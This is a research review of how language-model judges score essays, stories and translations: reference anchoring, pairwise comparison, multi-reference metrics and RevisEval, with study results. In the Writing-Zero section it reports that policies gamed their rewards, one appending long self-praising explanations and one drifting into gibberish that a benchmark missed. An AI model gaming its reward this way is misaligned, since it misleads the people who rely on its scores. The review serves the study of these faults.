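| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The numbers are the average distance, in points, between each judge's scores and the experts' scores. A reference solution helped every judge, though it helped DeepSeek-R1 only slightly. A marking scheme helped more. Once a judge had the scheme, adding the full solution helped only o3 and seemed to make the other five slightly worse, though most of these differences are within the margins of error.

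With neither aid, all six judges were too generous, by between 0.9 and 2.6 points on average. Most of the proofs were poor, and even the best model earned 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems, so anything that made a judge stricter would tend to bring its scores closer to the experts'. The averages also combine proofs that follow the reference's approach with proofs that take another, so they could hide a penalty on unusual proofs. Ma and colleagues told their experts to credit valid alternatives, but the experts also used the marking scheme.

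In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct comparison for essays. They had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mark 55 scripts from a physics course, each containing five short essays on subjects such as the debate between Kuhn and Popper. The models marked the scripts with no guidance, then with the course's marking guide, which lists taught content and ideas that an essay might include. In a third condition, the models also had five sample scripts with marks given by people.

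The human markers gave an average of 66 out of 100. The models averaged 52 without the guide and 54 with it. The guide brought GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 closer to the human marks but moved Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 further away. The sample scripts raised the models' average to 64 and cut the typical error from 10–25 marks, depending on the model, to 3–6.

Despite this apparent success, the models ranked the scripts in an order almost unrelated to the human one. Their marks were close to those people usually give, but didn't reflect which essays people preferred. A marker who gave every script 65 would also have come close to the human marks. Yeadon and colleagues interpret the result cautiously because their human markers also barely agreed on the order, with an average correlation of 0.05 between pairs. No judge could have agreed well with such a standard, so the result doesn't show whether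 the guide or the samples improved the judging.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures anchoring on arguments directly. To do so, a researcher would need a reference r, a good essay a that resembles it and an equally good essay c that argues something else. The judge would score both essays with and without the reference, and the effect would be

[J(q, r, a) − J(q, a)] − [J(q, r, c) − J(q, c)].

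The first bracket is how much the reference changes a's score, and the second is how much it changes c's. Subtracting the second from the first removes any shift common to both scores, such as the judge scoring everything more harshly once it has a reference. In the promise example, suppose a judge gives the quality scores without the reference and the likeness scores with it. Essay A goes from 8 to 9 and essay C from 9 to 4, so the effect is 1 − (−5), or 6 points.

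Nobody seems to have published an experiment that does this for sound arguments missing from the reference. The closest is another part of the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, which used model-written answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The same five models marked each answer with no solution to refer to, with the correct solution, and with a false one containing, for example, a flipped sign or a number ten times too large.

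Human markers had given full marks to 652 of the answers. On these, the models' average error was between 4% and 12% of the available marks when they were given no solution or the correct one, and between 29% and 60% when they were given the false one. Since the answers deserved full marks, all of this error came from wrongly withholding marks. The prompt told the models to credit a different method if it was clearly correct, but this evidently did little to prevent the error.

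Krumdick and colleagues found much the same on their finance and mathematics questions when people edited the references to be wrong. The judges' average kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a wrong one, and in most of the additional errors the judge was too strict. Judges occasionally detected the mistake and rejected the reference.

In the physics study, rank correlation partly hid the damage done by the false solution. Across all 1,151 answers, the models' average mark had a rank correlation with the human marks of 0.85 when the models had no solution and 0.77 when they had the false one. A correlation of 0.77 would look respectable in a report on a new judge, but many fully correct answers had lost a large part of their marks.

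These experiments show that judges will mark down a correct answer because it contradicts the reference, but the size of the loss may differ for essays. It could be smaller, because a reference essay on a disputed question is usually defensible rather than false, and a capable judge may know that informed people disagree about the question. It could also be larger, because a judge can sometimes catch a flipped sign by redoing the calculation but has no comparable way to check whether a promise still binds after the person who received it has died.

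## Comparing two texts with no reference

A judge with no reference can still compare two essays on the same question. It might be able to tell that C argues better than B without first deciding the right answer about promises to the dead. Two systems that train models on such comparisons have improved the models' writing enough for people to notice. In direct tests, however, the judges' choices often differ from people's, especially on quality and originality.

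### From verdicts to scores

The judge compares each pair of texts in both orders to guard against position bias. Five texts make 10 pairs, so a full comparison takes 20 calls to the judge, while pointwise scoring would take five.

The simplest way to turn verdicts into scores is the win rate, the share of a text's comparisons that it wins. Suppose a judge ranks the promise essays by quality. C beats the other three, A beats B and D, and B beats only D, so the win rates are 1 for C, 2/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 0 for D.

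Win rates are misleading if some texts face weaker opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by giving each text i a strength sᵢ and setting the probability that i beats j to

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. Suppose C beats A in 8 comparisons out of 12, and A beats B in 9 out of 12, but the judge never compares C with B. The odds are 2 to 1 for C over A and 3 to 1 for A over B. If we set B's strength at 0, A's is ln 3, or about 1.10, and C's is ln 6, or about 1.79. The model predicts that C would beat B with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Many benchmarks convert these strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a gap of 400 points. On that scale, C would be 311 points above B.

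### Position, cycles and confident prose

Reversing the order exposes position bias but doesn't remove it. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the first of two texts the higher score about 60% of the time, although the text people preferred came first in exactly half the comparisons. At first, a judge they fine-tuned tended to favour the second text. When a verdict depends on the order, the usual remedy is to count it as a tie, so the comparison provides no useful information about that pair.

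Verdicts can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of strengths fits such results. Each text has one win and one loss, so win rates and the Bradley-Terry model both rate the three equal. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistencies of this kind in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

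A more serious fault for essays is that surface features can sway the judge. Tripathi and colleagues had four open models judge pairs of answers from MT-Bench. Another model then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, under instructions not to change its factual content, including any mistakes. The judges changed their verdict in favour of the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. When the same judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the rewriting reversed the order of the scores in only about 9% of cases. The figures were similar for all three styles and for models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

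In another experiment, judges evaluated how well pairs of answers followed a set of formatting instructions. Both answers in each pair followed the instructions fully. The pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, even though the prompt allowed ties. The pointwise judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases.

This is good evidence for pointwise scoring when a judge can check the criteria, as it can with formatting rules, but weaker evidence for pointwise scoring of essays. Confident or sophisticated prose may be part of what makes an essay good, so some of the changed verdicts could be reasonable. A low rate of change also doesn't show that a judge is good, since a judge that gave every essay a 5 would never change its verdict. The pointwise judges did reliably rank answers that followed the instructions above answers that broke them, but a judge can spot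 a missing bullet point much more easily than a gap in an essay's argument.

Even so, the result is a reason to be careful in judging essay B, whose writer mostly asserts a view. B may simply look more confident next to an essay whose writer takes objections seriously.

### Writing-Zero: one opponent drawn at random

Jia and colleagues at Alibaba used pairwise verdicts to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write, mainly in Chinese. They first trained a judge from the same base model on about 10,000 pairs of texts with known preferences. For each pair, the judge writes down principles suited to the task, criticises both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. They rewarded the judge for scoring the preferred text higher, with a smaller reward if the gap was under two points.

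The policy then writes a group of texts for each task, 16 in the example Jia and colleagues give. A program picks one of the 16 at random as a temporary comparison text, and the judge compares the others with it. A text gets a reward of +1 if it scores higher than the comparison text and −1 otherwise. Training uses these rewards directly, without subtracting the group's average as GRPO does. This method takes 15 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

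Making fewer comparisons makes the rewards noisier. If A is the comparison text in the promise example, C gets +1, and B and D get −1. If D is the comparison text, A, B and C all get +1, so training encourages the weak essay B as much as the strong ones. But over many draws, a text with win rate w gets an average reward of 2w − 1. That is +1 for C, +1/3 for A, −1/3 for B and −1 for D, the same order as a full set of comparisons would give. To limit the noise, the program skips a task if the verdicts are too lopsided. With 16 texts, this happens when 13 or more get the same reward, which is likely if the comparison text is unusually good or bad.

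Jia and colleagues compared this method with GRPO using a conventional pointwise reward model, which gives each text a single score. They ran both methods starting from the base model and from a version they had already fine-tuned.

| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base, then pointwise reward | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base, then pairwise reward (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
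| Fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned, then pointwise reward | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned, then pairwise reward (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two tests rank the rewards differently. Jia and colleagues discount the 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, because the policy that earned it had started to produce gibberish, which the benchmark did not penalise. The scores on the in-house test come from a reward model fitted to human preferences on the same set of tasks.

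People also compared the models' texts on 166 tasks. They preferred Writing-R1 to the fine-tuned model it started from on 47 tasks and preferred the starting model on 13, with 106 ties. Against the model trained with a pointwise reward, Writing-R1 won on 28 tasks and lost on 18, with 120 ties. Its lead over the starting model is clear, but its lead over the pointwise-reward model could easily be due to chance.

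The clearest advantage of the pairwise reward was that it was harder to exploit. A policy trained from the base model with a pointwise reward learned to append long explanations of how well its text met the request, on average about seven times as long as Writing-Zero's.

The pairwise judge trained the better policy even though it was less accurate than the pointwise model. It picked the text people preferred in 57.5% of pairs on one set of Chinese writing and 54.8% on another, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for the pointwise model. Jia and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to its much smaller training set. It may have trained the policy better because it compares texts, because it writes a critique first, or because the training algorithm was different. All three changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

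### Rubric Curriculum RL: every story against every other

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) did separate the effect of pairwise rewards from that of their other changes. They trained Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, to write short fiction and used a frozen copy of it as the judge. The judge therefore has only the abilities the policy had at the start of training, so the method relies on a model being better at recognising a good story than at writing one.

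They express the benefit of picking the better of two stories as a product:

expected gain = μ × ν.

Here, μ is the average difference in quality between two stories the policy writes, and ν is how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two stories typically differ by two points out of ten and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, the expected gain is 2 × 0.25, or half a point. Motwani and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of training, a small update improves the policy in proportion to this product. Training stalls if the stories all become equally good or if the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the judge tends to prefer the worse story, training makes the writing worse.

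For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories. The judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time, such as the coherence of the plot, and a story's reward is its win rate. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion counts for half the reward, and the older ones share the other half equally. Once all thirteen criteria are in use, the judge makes 364 comparisons per prompt (28 pairs × 13 criteria).

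Motwani and colleagues chose 100 steps after training models on one criterion at a time. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. They also argue that win rates are harder to exploit than absolute scores because the average win rate in a group is always one half. A trick that impresses the judge gives no advantage once every story uses it, but until then it helps the stories that do.

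The main ablation varies whether the judge compares stories or scores them one by one, and whether it receives the criteria gradually or all at once.

| Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, all criteria at once | 57.5 | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| Pointwise, criteria added gradually | 55.7 | 61.4 | 79.6 |
| Pairwise, all criteria at once | 69.6 | 68.2 | 82.0 |
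| Pairwise, criteria added gradually (full method) | 73.9 | 69.3 | 80.9 |

The first two columns show the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's. The third column shows a rubric score, which was 77.0 for the original model.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the pairwise comparisons. They add 12 to 18 points on FictionBench and 7 to 8 on Creative Writing v3, but less than 2 on LechMazur. Adding the criteria gradually makes a much smaller difference, and the effect depends on the order in which they are added. In three further runs with random orders, the win rate on Creative Writing v3 was 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1%. Motwani and colleagues describe performance as strong across orderings, but 51.4% is barely better than the untrained model. FictionBench uses only 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times, so a gap of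 a few points there may be noise.

Human readers preferred the trained model's stories too. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and chose the trained model's 70.5% of the time. This is the strongest evidence that reference-free comparison can teach a model to write better. However, the annotators compared the full method only with the original model, so their choices don't show that pairwise rewards work better than pointwise ones.

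Elo ratings and rubric scores also don't always match win rates. On FictionBench, the trained model's lead of 181 Elo points corresponds to its 73.9% win rate. On Creative Writing v3, its lead of 577 points would imply a win rate of about 96% by the usual formula, but it won 69.3% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5, another judge on that benchmark, preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the original model's (40.0 against 40.8).

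Motwani and colleagues then used the method to train a model on health questions, where pairwise comparison added little. With criteria added gradually, pointwise rewards improved scores by 13.4% and pairwise rewards by 14.6%. They suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easy to check one answer at a time. This fits what Tripathi and colleagues found about formatting rules. Pointwise scoring seems to work well when the judge can check the criteria, while pairwise comparison seems more useful when a score of 7 has no clear meaning. That is probably the case for most criteria for a good argument, though neither study tested arguments.

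### Can the comparison text become an anchor?

A later paper, *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), calls Writing-Zero's randomly chosen text a "dynamic anchor". The judge compares other texts with it, but it should cause much less anchoring than a reference does. The judge has no reason to think that the text is good, and other texts earn their reward by beating it, whether or not they resemble it. It also changes from one task to the next. The Writing-Zero team considered using the best text from the previous round instead, but found that the policy soon surpassed it.

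The comparison text could still influence what the judge pays attention to. *Open Rubric System* makes this explicit by having the judge list the differences between two texts and write its criteria from them. Next to essay A, C stands out most for its opposite conclusion and B for its thin argument. A judge that disagrees with C may therefore penalize it more for its conclusion when comparing it with A than with another essay on the same side as C.

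Tripathi and colleagues found a related effect when they had Llama 3 models rank three answers at once, then replaced one of them. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the replaced answer's position. So how a judge ranks two answers can depend on what else is in the prompt, though the experiment doesn't show that the judges favoured whichever answer resembled the third.

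Comparing every text with every other, as Rubric Curriculum RL does, makes any single opponent less important, but the group could itself act as a reference. Suppose seven of eight essays say the promise still binds, and only C disagrees. With a fair judge, C could still win all seven of its comparisons. With a judge who slightly prefers the usual answer, C would be at a disadvantage in all seven and would lose some it would otherwise have won.

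This risk may be greater if the judge is a copy of the policy, because the judge would probably write the same view the policy usually does. Kumar and colleagues suspected that a judge with no reference compares answers with the one it would have given. If so, a copy of the policy would compare them with the majority view, and training could make unusual conclusions rarer even without a reference in the prompt.

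Neither training study tested for this. Motwani and colleagues found that their policy kept 93% of its original entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, compared with 73% for the version that used pointwise rewards and all criteria at once. But a model can vary its wording a lot and still always reach the same conclusion.

### Agreement on which story is better

If the formula μ × ν is right, a judge is useful for training only when it picks the better text more often than chance. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) checked this on 30 pairs of short stories. The same model wrote both stories in a pair from the same brief, which it received all at once for one story and in instalments for the other. One person rated each pair without knowing which was which, on a five-point scale from "A clearly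 better" to "B clearly better".

A language model then judged the same pairs. Its verdict matched the person's in 63.3% of pairs on how well the stories followed the brief (weighted kappa 0.544), but in only 40.0% on creative quality (kappa 0.078). The second result is hardly better than chance, since guessing evenly among the three possible outcomes, including a tie, would match about a third of the time.

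The judge's preferences were fairly stable but differed from the raters', so inconsistency doesn't explain the poor result. When Singh and colleagues reversed the order of the stories, the judge kept its verdict on creative quality in 83.3% of pairs and on following the brief in 76.7%. Asking it to record evidence before giving a verdict made it slightly less consistent on both measures.

With 30 pairs, the true rate of agreement on quality could be from about 25% to 58%. The human verdicts are also unreliable, since each comes from one person. In a separate part of the study, three people scored 100 stories from 1 to 5. Their agreement was low, from 0.04 for originality to 0.23 for craft, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pointwise scores from language models correlated reasonably well with the average of the three people's scores for craft (0.62) and structure (0.63), but less well for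 originality (0.44).

The judge in the pairwise test might therefore have shown higher agreement if it had been compared with the average of several raters. The two tests differ in too many ways to show that pointwise scoring is more accurate. But people agreed with each other least on originality, and model scores also correlated least with human scores on it, which is a problem for any design meant to protect unusual work.

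### Recognising a new idea

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested judges directly on originality. They took abstracts submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and kept only those whose reviewers agreed about whether the idea was new. They then paired novel abstracts from the top tenth of their research area by rating with unoriginal ones from the bottom tenth. In a second set of pairs, an idea generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the unoriginal human one.

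Six models judged each pair three times in each order, and the idea chosen more often won. An even split was a tie and counted as half a correct answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last three columns use the same pairs of human and generated ideas.

| Judge | Two human ideas, standard prompt | Human and generated, standard prompt | "Which was judged novel?" | "Which is novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
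| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.2 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.0 | 66.6 | 82.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.4 | 77.3 | 84.4 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4 | 80.5 | 94.8 | 45.8 |

The judges did fairly well on pairs of human ideas, but these came from opposite ends of the ratings and should have been easy to tell apart. On pairs with a generated idea, the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In the fourth column, the judge was told that conference reviewers found one idea novel and the other not, and was asked to identify the novel one. In the last column, it was asked only which idea is novel. Switching from the first prompt to the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points if ties count as failures. It also changed the model's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, and at most one of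 the two verdicts on each of those pairs can be right.

The better prompt can't solve the problem for essays. A marker comparing two essays doesn't know in advance that exactly one is original, so a prompt that included this claim would often be wrong.

The labels for generated ideas depend on the assumption that a simple request to an older model doesn't produce ideas as original as those in the best conference papers. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest pairwise judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time. Even if some labels are wrong, the verdicts still changed.

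Sternlicht and colleagues also asked the same models whether a single idea was novel enough for a top conference. The average of the F1 scores for novel and unoriginal ideas ranged from 60.7 to 80.5 on human ideas, though these figures aren't directly comparable with pairwise accuracy. Pairwise verdicts were less sensitive than single-idea verdicts to changes in the set-up when both ideas were human, but not when ideas were generated.

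Giving the judges abstracts of related work helped only some of them. One judge had correctly called an idea novel, but after reading papers on each of its two components, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". A reference might have a similar effect on the judging of essay C, whose premises about claims and waivers may each be familiar even if the whole argument is not. The judge's reversal is only an illustration, since Sternlicht and colleagues picked the ten cases they examined because the related work had turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

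### Expert taste in research proposals

Research proposals are closer to arguments than stories are, because a reader has to decide whether the problem matters and whether the plan would address it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judges on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in a benchmark called TASTE. A model wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them individually, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

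At first, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these judgments 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs, just above chance. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all scored within the range that guessing could produce.

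Comparing proposals directly seems to have helped little. When Fable 5 scored one proposal at a time, its scores put the right proposal first in 58% of pairs, almost the same as in direct comparison. More reasoning helped more, raising its pairwise accuracy from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. The models also showed a large position bias. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that changed most tended to be the least accurate.

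The judges also put too much weight on the question that had prompted each proposal. Despite the rubric's instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, they seemed to base 42% of their verdicts on this when both proposals in a pair answered the same one. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on these 18 pairs. An essay marker can't remove the question, because an essay has to answer it. But a judge with this habit might prefer B, which states the expected answer at once, to C, which first has to explain what a promise is.

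## Giving the judge several references, or one fitted to the text

If one reference makes a judge too narrow, a designer can add more references instead of removing it. Researchers in machine translation have long done this, because a sentence can have many good translations. BLEU, a metric from 2002, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, or with any of several references. But human translators are expensive, and many test sets still have a single reference. WMT22, a 2022 translation contest, supplied only one English reference for each Chinese sentence.

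### Many wordings of one answer

Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had a language model write the missing references. In their example, the human reference begins "The apple is my most loved fruit" and a system's translation begins "My favorite fruit is apple". The translation means the same but gets a BLEU score of only 0.014. Adding three rewordings of the reference raises the score to 0.251.

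Their method, Div-Ref, creates new references by paraphrasing the human one. Plain requests for a paraphrase mostly produced versions with individual words swapped, so they asked ChatGPT for more varied instructions and selected ten, such as changing the sentence structure, the voice or the level of formality. GPT-3.5 followed each instruction once, producing ten new references for each original. A second GPT-3.5 model judged that 94.6% of the new references kept the original meaning.

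The judge or metric then scores the text against each reference separately, and a program combines the scores. If r₀ is the original reference and r₁ to rₙ are the new ones, the two usual rules are

maximum = max[J(q, r₀, c), J(q, r₁, c), …, J(q, rₙ, c)]

mean = [J(q, r₀, c) + J(q, r₁, c) + … + J(q, rₙ, c)] / (n + 1).

Tang and colleagues mainly used the maximum. The table shows how closely four metrics' rankings of Chinese-to-English translations of individual sentences matched expert ratings. The measure is Kendall's tau, roughly the share of pairs ordered as the experts did minus the share ordered the other way. BERTScore compares texts by meaning as well as wording, and BLEURT and COMET are small models trained to predict human ratings.

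| Metric | One reference | Eleven, maximum | Eleven, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.145 | 0.194 | 0.166 |
| BERTScore | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| BLEURT | 0.361 | 0.377 | 0.355 |
| COMET | 0.356 | 0.368 | 0.339 |

Over all six metrics in this test, using the maximum raised the correlation by 0.029 on average, while using the mean lowered it by 0.011. A good translation needs to match only one good wording, and the mean penalises it for not matching the others. The maximum also makes bad references fairly harmless. When Tang and colleagues removed the rewordings that had changed the meaning, the results were almost the same.

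The extra references also helped on other tasks. A ChatGPT judge agreed better with human ratings of news summaries on all four qualities tested, including coherence and relevance. On image captions, where the task is to pick the caption people preferred, nearly every metric became more accurate, by up to 3.6 points in the settings where one caption was clearly weaker.

In *Towards Multiple References Era*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated references from the source text, with the human reference as an optional guide. Their method, LLM-Ref, uses GPT-3.5 to write 40 translations of each sentence, and an optional filter drops those that overlap too much with the rest. They too found that taking the maximum over the references helped the trained metrics and that averaging hurt them.

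They measured how often a metric put two translation systems in the same order as the experts did. For a variant of BLEU, agreement rose from 74.1% to 79.6% with the extra references, and to 81.3% with the filter. It rose from 84.7% to 86.4% for BLEURT and from 83.6% to 85.4% for COMET. But the filter slightly lowered the BLEU variant's correlation with ratings of individual sentences, and rating sentences is closer to marking a single essay than ranking systems is.

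These gains don't show that a judge will accept a different conclusion. Div-Ref varies the wording but keeps the meaning. LLM-Ref has more freedom, but every good translation must still keep the meaning of the source sentence. Ten rewordings of the reference essay on promises would all keep its conclusion that the promise still binds. Essay C would resemble none of them, so its highest score across the eleven references would still be low.

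### Two references that disagree

To help C, a designer needs references that differ in substance. Suppose the judge has the original reference, which says the promise binds, and a second good essay, which says it lapses at death. Suppose also that a fifth essay, E, argues that the dead person's heirs inherit the claim with the rest of the estate, so the promise binds unless they waive it. E is as good as C, but neither reference contains its argument.

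The scores below are again fictional, and the judge again scores only likeness.

| Essay | Likeness to "it binds" | Likeness to "it lapses" | Maximum | Mean | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repeats the first reference well | 9 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 8 |
| B: repeats the first reference weakly | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| C: argues soundly that it lapses | 4 | 9 | 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| D: poor | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
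| E: argues soundly for a third view | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

Taking the maximum raises C's score from 4 to 9, level with A. Taking the mean also puts C level with A, but both lose marks for not resembling the reference they disagree with. The mean therefore favours essays that don't take a side. An essay that summarised both sides without choosing might score 7 for likeness to each reference. Its mean of 7 would beat both A and C, although its maximum, also 7, would be two points below theirs.

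Neither rule helps E, which ties with D at 4. If these maximum scores were rewards in training, subtracting the group's average of 6.6 would give C a signal of +2.4, up from −2 with one reference. E would get −2.6, the same as the muddled essay. A third reference that argued from inheritance would raise E's score, but someone would have to think of that argument first. Several references enlarge the set of approved answers, but a judge can still anchor on that set.

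More references also give a bad answer more chances to pass. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a bad answer 5% of the time when comparing it with one reference. With ten references and independent mistakes, at least one comparison would wrongly accept it 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real mistakes overlap, so the increase would usually be smaller, but taking the maximum score still makes the judge reject fewer good answers and accept more bad ones. B already benefits from this, since one strong resemblance is enough to give a weak essay a 7.

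### What language-model judges do with several references

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had a language-model judge mark arguments against references that reach opposite conclusions. In the nearest recent test, Shi and colleagues gave their eleven open judges references from different frontier models, one at a time, and took a majority vote of the verdicts. With the explicit-guidance prompt, agreement with human raters, averaged over four datasets, was 78.9% for the vote and 78.2% for a single GPT-4o reference. With the "closest match wins" prompt, it was 77.9% and 77.0%.

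These gains are small, and some of them could come from voting itself, which evens out a judge's random mistakes. On MT-Bench, the dataset with the most open-ended conversation, the explicit-guidance vote added only 0.1 points. The frontier models also weren't told to disagree with one another. On tasks where good answers look alike, their references were probably similar, so the test gives little evidence about opposed references.

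Developers of factual tests use multiple references more often. In *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse websites, GPT-5.1 judges the answers that simpler programs can't check. If a question has several acceptable answers, the judge compares the agent's answer with each one in a separate call. It accepts the agent's answer if any of them matches, which is the maximum rule applied to yes-or-no verdicts.

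*CLEV* (2025) puts all the acceptable answers in one prompt. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, this brought the judges' acceptance rates closer to people's. People accepted 67.0% of a model's answers, while four judges accepted between 63.0% and 66.0% with the references and between 76.0% and 84.7% without them. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, people accepted 94.7%, but the judges accepted only 84.7% to 90.3% with the references. The paper attributes this gap to the judges' difficulty with multiple references. But the judges accepted almost the same shares without references, so the references may not be the cause.

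For essays, it could matter a lot whether the judge sees the references in one prompt or in separate calls. A judge that sees two good essays with opposite conclusions side by side might infer that the grade doesn't depend on the conclusion. It can't infer this from separate calls, because each presents one essay as the model answer. Shi and colleagues wrote prompts that show three references together and ask either for overall similarity to the set or for the best match to any one of them. Both versions still ask about resemblance, which doesn't help E.

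Other designs use several answers without presenting any of them as the one to match. A judge can see rated examples alongside a rubric, or a developer can combine several answers into one and derive a rubric from the result.

### A reference made from the text itself

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead give each text its own reference in *REVISEVAL*. They had noticed that a reference is more useful the more it resembles the texts being judged. In one test, they used GPT-4's answers to MT-Bench questions as references and picked whichever answer was more similar to the reference. Their picks agreed with people's more often when the answers were closer to the reference. A judge with no reference did about equally well at every level of similarity.

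Their method, RevisEval, has two steps:

1. A reviser, which is also a language model, receives the task, the text and a criterion such as fluency, and rewrites the text to improve it on that criterion. If the text is already good enough, the reviser returns it unchanged.
2. The judge scores the original text, with the revision as its reference.

The reviser R produces r* = R(q, c), and the score is J(q, r*, c). A good reviser should add answers to the objections that essay B ignored, so the judge can see what B lacks by comparing the two versions. It should leave C mostly unchanged, still arguing that the promise lapses. The score then depends much more on how much the text needed to change than on which side it took.

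Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 as both reviser and judge on four tasks with human ratings. The table shows the rank correlation between its scores and people's, where 1 means that both give the same order. For comparison, they tried Div-Ref on two of the tasks, averaging the judge's scores over ten rewordings of the human reference.

| Reference shown to GPT-4 | Summaries | Translation | Describing data | Story endings |
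|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| One written by a person | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Ten rewordings of it (Div-Ref) | 0.44 | – | – | 0.27 |
| Revision of the text (RevisEval) | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.35 |

The story endings are the closest of these tasks to an open question, and a good human reference clearly made the judging worse. One story begins with a two-year-old eating an apple. In the human ending the child chokes at a party, and in the model's ending he drops some apples he brought from class, so the first ending is of little use for marking the second. A smaller judge, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned, did even worse, with its correlation falling from 0.32 to 0.10 when given the human reference.

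Ten rewordings of the reference raised GPT-4's correlation on stories only from 0.25 to 0.27, still well below the 0.33 it reached with no reference. On summaries, though, they worked better than anything else in the table. This is good evidence that varied wording helps when the content is largely fixed and does little when the content is open. Taking the maximum instead of the mean might have done somewhat better here, but all ten rewordings would still describe a choking child.

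RevisEval undid the damage but added little else. GPT-4's correlation on stories was only 0.02 higher with a revision than with no reference, a difference that could be noise with 1,000 endings. The fine-tuned Llama judge's correlation was 0.32 either way. When correlation was measured on the scores themselves instead of their order, the Llama judge did worse with a revision (0.29) than with no reference (0.35).

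For pairwise judging, the reviser picks one of the two texts at random and rewrites it, using the other, which may or may not be better, as guidance. The next table shows how often GPT-4 then chose the answer people preferred. AlpacaFarm consists of varied, mostly open-ended instructions.

| Reference shown to GPT-4 | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 70.9% | 72.6% |
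| GPT-4's own answer | 81.5% | 67.7% | 79.9% |
| Revision of one of the texts | 83.0% | 72.9% | 79.0% |

A fixed reference again helped most on LLMBar, where one answer is objectively better, and hurt on the more open AlpacaFarm. Judging with the revision as the reference scored higher than judging without a reference on all three sets, by 1.8 to 6.4 points. RevisEval needs two model calls instead of the usual one, but the extra computation doesn't explain the gain, since a vote over three reference-free verdicts left GPT-4 at 81.2%, 71.9% and 74.9%.

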